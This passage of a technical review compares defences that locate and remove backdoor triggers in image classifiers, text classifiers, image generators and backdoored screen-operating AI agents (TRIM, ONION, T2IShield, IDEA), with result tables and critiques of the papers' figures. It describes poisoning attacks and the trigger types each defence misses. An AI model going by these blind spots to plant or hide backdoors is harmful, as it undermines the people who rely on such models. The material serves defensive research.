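1. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a ready-made network from 2023, places a regular grid of points on the image and outlines whatever lies at each point. TRIM drops very small outlines and those that lie mostly inside others, and merges those that overlap heavily.
2. It discards every region that covers more than 25% of the image.
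3. A second ready-made network turns each remaining region into a list of features. If the features closely match those of a region that TRIM has already examined, it reuses the earlier verdict.
4. It inpaints each unfamiliar region separately, leaving the rest of the image as it was, and classifies the result.
5. If the prediction differs from the original one, it flags the region.
6. It merges all flagged regions into one mask, inpaints the original image once over that mask, and returns the new prediction.

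For small images, TRIM fills a region with the Telea algorithm, which computes each missing pixel as a weighted average of nearby known pixels. For larger photographs, it uses the diffusion model Stable Diffusion.

The comparison in step 3 uses

similarity = exp(−γ × squared distance between the two lists of features)

which is 1 for identical lists and falls towards 0 as they differ, at a speed set by γ. TRIM reuses a verdict when the similarity is above 0.9. Because it compares what regions look like and not where they are, it can recognise a trigger that has moved, which NEO can't do with its stored position.

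In one example, a yellow square in the corner of a photograph caused a network to label a cassette player as a tench, a kind of fish. TRIM removed the player's door, a computer mouse, a sheet of paper and several other things, and the label stayed the same. When it removed the yellow square, the label changed to "cassette player". On a stop sign with a patch trigger, removing single letters or parts of the pole didn't change the label, but removing the patch restored "stop sign".

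### Why the filter comes before the test

Removing the main object can change the prediction even when the image has no trigger, as in the pomeranian photograph. If TRIM tested every region, it would flag the object in many clean images and then erase it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy therefore filter out the large regions, which are likely to be the main object or the background, before they treat a changed prediction as evidence of a trigger.

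The filter can't screen out small regions that matter, such as the digits on a speed-limit sign. NEO would check such a region by pasting it onto clean images, but TRIM has no clean images, so it treats the changed prediction as enough evidence. TRIM also removes misleading things that nobody planted. In a test with handwritten labels, a model classified a fire extinguisher with a blank sticky note as a car, then classified it correctly after TRIM repaired the image.

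A false alarm in TRIM almost always turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. When the network classifies a clean image correctly and TRIM flags one region, the final repair repeats the repair that changed the prediction, so TRIM returns a wrong label. If this explanation is right, clean accuracy should fall by an amount about equal to the false-alarm rate, and it does in the four tests with both figures.

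The 25% limit also restricts which triggers TRIM can find. If the trigger belongs to a region larger than that, TRIM never examines it.

### Results on single triggers

The main tests used ResNet-50 networks with 10% of their training images poisoned. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 224 pixels a side to give SAM more pixels to segment. The "physical" trigger is a simulated physical patch, the label-consistent attack leaves the labels of poisoned images correct, and the dynamic trigger varies in appearance or position.

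| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.17% | 3.30% | 91.29% | 87.22% |
| Blended | 100.00% | 6.13% | 90.98% | 87.87% |
| Physical | 99.99% | 4.70% | 93.72% | 84.50% |
| Label-consistent | 99.01% | 1.16% | 92.03% | 82.53% |
| Dynamic | 93.53% | 3.56% | 91.41% | 87.01% |
| Average | 97.94% | 3.77% | 91.89% | 85.83% |

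TRIM's figures are averages over five runs, and none of its attack success rates varied by much more than half a percentage point. Attack success stayed below 6% with 5% to 20% of the training images poisoned.

On ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, TRIM reduced average attack success from 78.45% to 5.06%, while clean accuracy fell from 81.58% to 76.81%. The 78.45% average is low because the dynamic attack succeeded only 10.46% of the time without any defence. Either that network barely had a backdoor or the figure is a misprint. Excluding the dynamic attack, average attack success fell from 95.5% to 4.8%.

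They also tested untargeted attacks, which count any wrong prediction as a success. The reported numbers are hard to reconcile with that definition. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after TRIM was 2.32%, which implies that the network classified almost 98% of the triggered images correctly. Yet it classified only 76.15% of clean images correctly after TRIM, and 89.45% without it. Perhaps the 2.32% was measured only on images that the network classified correctly without the trigger, but even then the gap is surprisingly wide.

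### Larger, multiple and sample-specific triggers

| Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 pixels, average of three attacks | 96.98% | 1.07% | 83.41% | 85.49% | not reported |
| Two separate triggers | 91.56% | 3.45% | 89.73% | 84.13% | 5.16% |
| Distributed | 88.21% | 2.03% | 86.45% | 84.56% | 2.92% |
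| Input-aware | 98.12% | 16.34% | 90.56% | 86.03% | 5.06% |
| VSSC, on ImageNet-10 | 91.61% | 5.13% | 84.17% | 78.73% | 6.19% |

The 7 by 7 trigger is larger than the usual one but covers less than 5% of a CIFAR-10 image, so it doesn't test the 25% limit. The rise in clean accuracy is odd, because TRIM lowered clean accuracy in every other row. For BadNets, it reportedly rises from 82.31% to 87.20%, and the higher figure is nearly the same as in the test with 3 by 3 triggers. ShrinkPad, a competing defence, has exactly the same clean accuracy in both tests (70.37%), although the two trigger sizes need differently trained networks. Some of these figures may therefore come from the networks used in the 3 by 3 test.

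Input-aware triggers, a sample-specific type, were the hardest for TRIM. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy explain that these patterns rarely match anything TRIM has stored and are hard to isolate as a region. Sun and colleagues had warned that searching with rectangular blockers may fail on these triggers because their patterns are so complex. TRIM's regions can have any shape, but one in six of these triggers still worked.

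VSSC (visible, semantic, sample-specific and compatible) triggers also vary from image to image, but TRIM removed them much more reliably than input-aware triggers. SAM can probably follow the outline of a visible trigger with a meaning, such as an added object. If so, input-aware triggers are difficult to remove more because of their shape than because they vary.

At the rates in the table, if 10 images in 10,000 contained a trigger, as in the earlier examples, TRIM would repair most of them but also alter about 290 to 620 clean images. Most of those clean images would then get a wrong label, so TRIM would cause many more errors than it prevented. A user might still accept this if an error that an attacker chooses is much more dangerous than a random one.

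### What did the "blended" trigger cover?

An attack success rate of 6.13% would be very surprising for a blended trigger that filled the whole image, because the target class should still have the highest score after any one region is removed.

According to the caption of the main table, however, the triggers are 3 by 3 pixels. The original blended triggers of 2017 filled the whole image, but researchers now also use the name for a small transparent patch. In BackdoorBox, a popular open-source toolbox of backdoor attacks and defences, the example blended attack uses a white 3 by 3 square in the corner, mixed in at 20% strength. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) follows the toolbox's defaults and uses a 3 by 3 patch for both BadNets and blended triggers. *SemPurify* (2026) instead uses a "Hello Kitty" picture as large as the CIFAR-10 image.

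Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy don't describe their blended pattern or say whether they used the toolbox. A faint patch fits both the caption and the result. In another set of tests, on handwritten digits, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs and Caltech-101 photographs, the blended trigger still worked more often after TRIM than BadNets or the physical patch, with attack success between 3.43% and 10.08%. This also fits a faint patch, which is probably harder for SAM to outline than a solid one. The 6.13% is therefore evidence about transparent patches, and TRIM's performance on whole-image patterns is still unknown. None of the tests used a warp like WaNet's, which adds no region that a segmentation model could outline.

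The caption's trigger size of 3 by 3 pixels can't be right for ImageNet-10, at least if it refers to the final image, because TRIM discards segments smaller than 32 pixels and a trigger that size has only nine. A separate test on ImageNet-10 used a 24 by 24 trigger. That trigger covers 0.9% of a 256 by 256 image, the same share as a 3 by 3 trigger on a CIFAR-10 image, so the main tests may well have used the larger size too.

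### How much depends on the settings

That separate test varied TRIM's settings on part of ImageNet-10. Without a defence, clean accuracy was 79.1% and attack success 90.7%.

| Setting | Value | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation ratio | 0.15 | 78.5% | 3.6% |
| Segmentation ratio | 0.35 | 62.0% | 9.3% |
| Segmentation ratio | 0.50 | 38.2% | 12.1% |
| Segmentation ratio | 0.75 | 37.4% | 12.4% |
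| Similarity threshold | 0.80 | 24.9% | 11.8% |
| Similarity threshold | 0.85 | 46.2% | 11.8% |
| Similarity threshold | 0.90 | 62.0% | 9.3% |
| Similarity threshold | 0.95 | 73.1% | 6.4% |

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy conclude that TRIM remains robust across a wide range of settings. Attack success stays low, but clean accuracy ranges from close to its original level to less than a third of it.

The paper describes the segmentation ratio as the proportion of candidate regions selected for repair. It may be another name for the 25% area limit, since both settings produce similar numbers of segments. If so, accuracy falls from 78.5% to 37.4% because a higher limit lets the main object into the test and TRIM erases it, which the filter is meant to prevent. The default of 0.25 would also lie between the settings that gave 78.5% and 62.0%, where accuracy drops steeply.

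The similarity threshold affects accuracy because TRIM reuses stored verdicts for similar regions. At 0.80, TRIM removes a harmless region without testing it if the region even loosely resembles a stored trigger. One early false alarm can then damage many later images, as a wrong stored position would in NEO. Raising the threshold from the default of 0.90 to 0.95 improved both clean accuracy and attack success, and added only 0.2 seconds per image.

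In another test, they varied the area limit and chose 0.25 because attack success was lowest between 0.2 and 0.3. A defender who has never seen the attack couldn't make that measurement. But the researchers kept the same value for the other attacks and datasets, so it doesn't seem to need tuning for each trigger.

Limits that were too low also left more triggers working. Attack success on ImageNet-10 was 10.5% with a limit of 10% of the image, compared with 3.2% with a limit of 20%. If the triggers covered only about 1% of the image, as in the test with 24-pixel patches, SAM must sometimes have put the trigger in the same segment as a much larger area around it. The repair can therefore remove a good part of the object along with the trigger.

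### Two triggers and two descriptions of the repair

The paper describes the last step in two ways. In the main text, TRIM merges all flagged regions and repairs them together. According to an appendix, in realistic use TRIM makes one pass per image and removes only the first trigger it detects, because handling several triggers would require testing more versions of the image.

The difference matters only if TRIM flags more than one region. If each of two triggers works on its own, TRIM flags neither and both versions fail. The low attack success with two triggers, 3.45%, suggests that this rarely happened in the test. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy caution that the result doesn't guarantee protection against arbitrary combinations. They describe an open limitation in which triggers interact in an image new to TRIM and removing any one of them has no effect.

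TRIM can also fail when an image has two triggers with different target classes, as in the appendix's examples. Suppose one trigger raises class A's logit to 12, the other raises class B's to 10, and the true class has a logit of 6. Removing A's trigger changes the prediction to B, so TRIM flags that region. Removing only B's trigger leaves the prediction at A, so TRIM doesn't flag it. TRIM therefore repairs only the first region and returns B, which is still wrong. If the attack success rate counts only predictions of A, this image will count as a successful defence. The two-trigger results don't include accuracy on the repaired images, which would reveal the error.

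They expect stored verdicts to help with this over time, because TRIM can recognise the stronger trigger in later images and focus on the rest. But as they describe the method, TRIM stores the features of every region it examines, including those that didn't change the prediction. It would therefore store B's trigger as harmless. If that trigger later appeared alone, TRIM would recognise it, reuse the wrong verdict and leave the trigger in place.

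### Seven seconds or five minutes

One repair with Stable Diffusion takes about 5.87 seconds on a single graphics card, and the method requires one for each unfamiliar region of a large photograph. An ImageNet-10 image has about 50 regions, so repairing them all would take almost five minutes, but the measured total is only about seven seconds per image. In the test of the area limit, the time works out to 0.14 seconds per region at every setting, about a fortieth of the time for one diffusion repair. TRIM may have used a faster method for the individual tests, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

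TRIM reuses stored verdicts, so it inpaints a smaller share of regions as it processes more images. After 1,000 images, it had to inpaint 10% of the regions on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ImageNet-10. At 28%, TRIM would inpaint 14 of a photograph's 50 regions with diffusion, which would take about 82 seconds if each region takes 5.87 seconds.

TRIM could run much faster with Telea inpainting, which takes 0.02 seconds per region, and MobileSAM, a small variant of SAM that segments an image in 0.022 seconds instead of 0.53. A ResNet-50 classifier takes 0.04 seconds per run, so 50 regions would take about three seconds in total. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy call TRIM "deployment-tunable" for this reason, but they don't report how well it removes triggers with MobileSAM.

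### Comparisons with other defences

The paper compares TRIM with ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image and pads its edges, the diffusion-based ZIP, and FLARE. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) isn't comparable, because it removes malicious samples from the training data before anyone trains the network. TRIM is for people who have neither the data nor control over training, so they couldn't choose FLARE instead.

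Results for the other two depend heavily on the set-up. *Lite-BD* (2026) also tested them on CIFAR-10, with other networks and possibly other triggers. These are the attack success rates that each defence left:

| Defence and trigger | In TRIM's comparison | In *Lite-BD* |
|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad, BadNets | 7.4% | 49.5% |
| ShrinkPad, blended | 7.1% | 29.9% |
| ZIP, BadNets | 5.6% | 100% |
| ZIP, blended | 3.6% | 6.4% |

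Both defences did better in TRIM's comparison, so there is no sign that the comparison disadvantaged them. But ZIP left 6% of attacks working in one set-up and all of them in another, so TRIM's own 3.3% might also change a lot on someone else's networks. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of TRIM yet.

The tests of TRIM omit the most informative comparison, which would be with the masked-autoencoder defence by Sun and colleagues. That defence also locates and repairs suspicious regions with access only to the predicted class, and *SemPurify* includes it among its standard baselines. In separate tests on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues' defence lowered clean accuracy by less than one point and TRIM lowered it by six. On ten classes of ImageNet photographs, each lowered it by about five. Because the networks and triggers differed, only testing both methods under the same conditions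 could show whether outlines from SAM work better than a fixed grid of squares.

Another 2026 paper, *A Unified Framework for Backdoor Trigger Segmentation* by Xue, Qian and Xu, makes outlining the trigger the main task and introduces a method for doing so for many kinds of trigger. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy cite it as evidence that analysing regions is worthwhile, and say that TRIM goes further by testing whether a region affects the prediction and then repairing it. However, they don't measure how closely TRIM's regions match the triggers. A low attack success rate doesn't show a close match, because a repair that removes the trigger along with much of its surroundings lowers the rate just as well.

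## 2020 to 2026: Removing words and screen elements

A sentence is already divided into words, so a defender looking for a trigger in a text doesn't have to guess how much to cover. Deleting a word removes all of it and leaves the other words in place. Screens are similarly divided into buttons, menus and lines of text.

### Deleting one word at a time

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents a defence for text classifiers. Almost all textual backdoors at the time worked by inserting a word or sentence that didn't fit its surroundings, such as "cf" in "I really love cf this 3D movie".

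ONION measures how natural a sentence is by its perplexity, which it computes with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. For a sentence of n words, the usual definition is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × sum of log p(word | the words before it) )

A perplexity of 50 means that the language model was, on average, as uncertain about each word as if it had to choose among 50 equally likely ones. ONION deletes each word in turn, puts it back before deleting the next, and computes

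suspicion of word i = perplexity of the sentence − perplexity without word i

It then removes every word whose suspicion score exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier. The defender uses clean texts to choose the threshold, or sets it to 0 if none are available.

In the paper's movie review examples, the triggers "tq" and "mn" scored 211 and 149. But the trigger "mb" scored 86.88 and the harmless word "soccer", in a different review, scored 86.90, so any threshold that removes "mb" also removes "soccer".

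On average, ONION lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by about one point. The table shows the attack success rates on BERT, a language model widely used at the time, with ONION in use. Without ONION, every rate was above 93%.

| Inserted trigger | Movie reviews | Offensive tweets | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 40.3% | 52.7% | 52.3% |
| Words of medium frequency | 32.9% | 22.5% | 13.5% |
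| Common words | 38.6% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| A fixed sentence | 75.6% | 58.7% | 36.6% |

The fixed sentence is hard to remove because its words fit together, so deleting one may not make the text more natural. The result for rare words is more surprising because they should stand out most, and the paper doesn't explain it.

Qi and colleagues looked more closely at rare words used as triggers in movie reviews. ONION deleted the trigger from 690 of 912 reviews. The backdoor still worked in 18% of those 690, and in all the reviews where the trigger remained, however many other words ONION deleted. Some of that 18% is probably ordinary error, because the network also misclassified about 9% of clean reviews. Only 56% of the words that ONION deleted from triggered reviews were triggers.

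ONION's results against newer attacks on large language models vary widely. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that, in tests on news articles, an attack called CBA succeeded between 26% and 50% of the time against ONION, depending on the model. Two other attacks, Sleeper and Paraesthesia, still succeeded at least 98% of the time.

### A test that never runs the classifier

ONION's search resembles NEO's, but its score comes entirely from GPT-2, whereas NEO checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. ONION's score is closer to the image score in Sun and colleagues' masked-autoencoder defence, which measures how well a square fits its surroundings.

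ONION therefore needs no access to the classifier. A customer of a prediction service can clean a text before sending it, and the method also works for models that return free text instead of a label. ONION can also handle two triggers that each work alone, because it can delete both without waiting for the prediction to change.

The disadvantage is that GPT-2 can't distinguish a trigger from any other odd word. ONION deletes names and rare words that have no special effect on the classifier, and it leaves triggers that read naturally. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that it works poorly against inserted sentences written to suit the context, word substitutions, and triggers that consist of a grammatical structure, which has no single word to delete.

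Other text defences use the classifier's predictions. *WeDef* (2022) describes a remove-and-compare test, which deletes a suspected word and checks whether the label changes. It also describes a text version of the confirmation test, which inserts a word into 100 clean texts and treats it as a trigger if the classifier mislabels more than 90% of them. RAP, which *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) compares with ONION, adds a specially constructed word that lowers the classifier's confidence on clean texts but not on triggered ones.

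A defender can test every possible one-word trigger in text. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words and 100 texts per word, this would take three million classifier runs. That is a lot of computation but possible, unlike trying every small image patch. Two-word triggers are much harder to test because the same vocabulary contains about 450 million pairs.

### Halving a prompt

An image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. If it has a backdoor, a trigger in the prompt can make it draw whatever the attacker chose. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, search for the trigger by splitting the prompt. (This is not the Wang who led Neural Cleanse.)

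The method first identifies suspicious prompts using the generator's cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word influences each part of the picture. In a normal prompt, words such as "dog" and "beach" have different maps, but a trigger tends to make the maps of all the words look alike. This step requires white-box access to the generator.

For each suspicious prompt, the search works like this:

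1. It generates a picture from the first half of the prompt and compares it with the original picture.
2. If the two are similar enough, it keeps the first half. Otherwise it does the same with the second half.
3. If neither half gives a similar picture, it stops and treats the prompt as a false alarm.
4. It splits the half it kept and repeats the process until one word is left.

Suppose that the trigger is "latte", that it makes the generator draw a particular cat, and that the prompt is "a cup of latte beside an open book":

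| Round | First half | Picture | Second half | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a cup of latte | the cat | beside an open book | not needed |
| 2 | a cup | a cup | of latte | the cat |
| 3 | of | something unrelated | latte | the cat |

The search finds "latte" after five new pictures, whereas deleting one word at a time would take eight. The difference grows with the length of the prompt. For a 64-word prompt, the search takes at most 12 pictures instead of 64.

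### When both halves contain part of the trigger

The method assumes that one half of the prompt always contains the complete trigger. This assumption fails for a trigger such as "beautiful cat", used in the EvilEdit attack, if the backdoor needs both words. Splitting "we photographed one beautiful cat in the garden" in the middle puts "beautiful" in one half and "cat" in the other. Neither half activates the backdoor, so the search stops and the method classifies the prompt as a false alarm, even though the first step had correctly flagged it.

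Moving the pair doesn't help, because Wang and colleagues keep splitting the prompt until a single word is left. If the early rounds keep "beautiful cat" together, the last round separates it. Stopping at two words would help only partly, because in an eight-word prompt the earlier splits would still separate two neighbouring words in three of their seven possible positions.

*TokenScanner* (2026), which checks the whole vocabulary for triggers in small add-on modules for image generators, found that most fragments of a trigger could also activate the backdoor, as could most of the word pieces that the text encoder represents similarly. If part of a trigger is enough, halving could still lead to one of the trigger's words.

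Wang and colleagues tested the search on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, a generator from 2022. The best setting used the network CLIP to measure how similar the pictures' content was, and required a similarity above 0.85. It reached an F1 score of 86.4%, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported triggers that are correct) and recall (the share of triggers found). The triggers were all single words or look-alike letters from other alphabets, so the result doesn't measure performance on longer triggers.

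The search took about 39 seconds per prompt, while generating one picture took 14 seconds, so the method searches only prompts that the attention maps have flagged. Splitting a prompt requires only the generated pictures, so a patient user of a generation service could do it without the model's weights.

Once the defender knows the trigger word, they can edit the model so that the word has no effect. An editing method called Refact lowered the average attack success rate from 97% to 1%. Another method, UCE, lowered it to 20% but also spoiled the pictures. These figures cover only the edited triggers, and other patterns can still activate the backdoor after a repair.

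### Replacing a word and keeping the rest

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, replace one word at a time and keep the rest of the prompt. (This is a different Li from the one who moved and recoloured triggers.) Their detector learns from clean prompts how the generator's internal values normally change from one step of image generation to the next, and gives each prompt an anomaly score S for its largest departure from that pattern. The suspicion of word i is

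C(i) = S(prompt) − median of S(prompt with word i replaced)

Li and colleagues take the median over several substitute words that have little meaning, because any single substitute might interact with the backdoor, just as a blocker's colour can resemble a trigger. They first test the substitutes on clean prompts and discard those that change the score too much.

Unlike halving, this approach suits a trigger such as "beautiful cat". Replacing either word breaks the pair, so both words should get a high suspicion score, wherever they are in the prompt. But if a prompt contained two triggers that each worked alone, replacing one would leave the other active and the score might hardly fall, whereas halving would find at least one of them. The method also requires the generator's weights and runs the generator for every combination of word and substitute.

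### Removing part of a screen

Some AI agents operate a computer or phone. They receive a screenshot and an instruction, such as "open the settings", and return an action, usually a click at a certain position. A backdoored agent follows its instructions until a trigger appears on the screen, then performs the action the attacker chose.

*IDEA* checks each action before the agent carries it out. It uses the agent's decision state, the 2,048 numbers in the last layer from which the agent produces the start of its action. On a normal screen, changing the instruction should change this state a lot, and removing something the instruction doesn't mention should change it little. With a trigger on the screen, changing the instruction can have little effect on the state, or removing something the instruction doesn't mention can have a large effect.

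The method measures both effects:

- It gives the agent up to four other instructions, each to click a different visible element, and takes the median change in the decision state.
- It picks four regions of the screen, removes them one at a time, and takes the largest change.

The regions come from the app's own list of screen elements, text recognition, a gradient-based saliency map, and a 4 by 4 grid. The agent converts small squares of the screenshot into lists of numbers called visual tokens. To remove a region, the method replaces its tokens with those of a slightly blurred copy. Like inpainting, this avoids putting a strange black box on the screen.

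Unusual screens produce large changes even without a trigger, so the method compares both results with those of clean screens that are equally unusual. Let u be how far the effect of removing a region lies above normal, and v how far the effect of changing the instruction lies below normal. The score is

score = √( max(u, 0)² + max(v, 0)² )

A high value of either u or v is therefore enough for an alarm, even if the other is low. To save time, the method skips the check when the decision state looks ordinary, which is true of about 95% of clean screens.

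### What the screen test found

The main tests used five backdoored versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model that handles images and text. The threshold was set to keep false alarms to at most 1% of clean screens, and the measured rates were between 0.6% and 0.8%.

| Trigger | Caught | Centre of the returned region lies on the trigger | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon in a corner, causes a fixed click | 100% | 86.2% | 0.546 |
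| Banner that the agent clicks | 100% | 99.3% | 0.160 |
| Icon in a random place that the agent clicks | 96.2% | 91.0% | 0.318 |
| Icon that makes the agent type a text | 99.9% | 49.4% | 0.428 |
| Faint pattern over the whole screen | 89.8% | always, because the trigger is everywhere | 0.016 |

For the first three triggers, the region usually shows a human operator where the trigger is but doesn't outline it. The banner has a low overlap because it is thinner than a grid cell.

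The blended overlay fills the screen, so an overlap of 0.016 means the returned region covers only about 1.6% of it. Detection still worked because removing even a small region changed the decision state more than it did on comparable clean screens. Changing the instruction contributed little to detection, since it had an unusually weak effect on only 19% of these screens.

The paper also tested ordinary occlusion by placing four black patches at random and measuring how much the action's probability fell. This caught at most 9% of the triggered screens for any trigger. For the corner icon and the banner, the area under the ROC curve was below 0.07, far worse than guessing, because the probability almost always fell less on triggered screens than on clean ones. The patches probably often hid something the normal action depended on but rarely hid the trigger. A detector that flagged unusually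 small falls would have separated the two kinds of screen much better, and this is essentially how STRIP works.

Removing regions contributes less to detection than one would expect from the design. A simple measure of how unusual the decision state is, with nothing removed, caught at least 99.9% of cases for each of three triggers and 89.1% for the blended trigger. It caught only 53.2% of cases with icons in random places, but most of the improvement there came from changing the instruction. Removing regions mainly helps by showing the operator where to look.

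The researchers chose the final formula after seeing results for these five triggers, so two later tests, run with the formula fixed, are better evidence. The method caught 97.5% of images with a new blended trigger and 88.3% of images with randomly placed icons on a larger model, with false alarms below 1%. Tightening the false-alarm target to 0.5% reduced the average detection rate on the original five triggers from 97.2% to 84.4%.

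If 10 screens in 10,000 contained a trigger, the method would catch nine or ten of them and also stop the agent on 60 to 80 clean screens. It passes each flagged action to a human instead of trying to correct the action itself. On a normal screen, it adds about 10% to the agent's running time. The method needs the model's weights to read the decision state and replace the visual tokens, so it can't check an agent that a company offers only as a service.

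### What counts as a region

The choice of region decides which triggers each method can locate:

| Method | What it removes | What it measures | Triggers it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | One word | Naturalness of the sentence | Natural sentences, grammatical structures |
| T2IShield | Half of the prompt | Similarity of the pictures | Words that work only together |
| Li and colleagues | One word, with a substitute | Anomaly inside the generator | Two triggers that each work alone |
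| IDEA | One screen region | Change in the decision state | Can detect patterns over the whole screen but not locate them |

Removing whole words or buttons solves the problem of choosing how much to cover only when the trigger fits inside one of them. A grammatical structure used as a trigger does not fit, because it is spread over the whole input, like an overlay blended into an image.

In a screenshot, a defender can cover either screen elements or the cells of a plain grid. When *IDEA* used only the 16 grid cells, detection of the blended overlay rose from 89.8% to 96.9%, but detection of randomly placed icons fell from 96.2% to 90.6%. The grid also located those icons much less accurately, and no returned region overlapped an icon by more than half.
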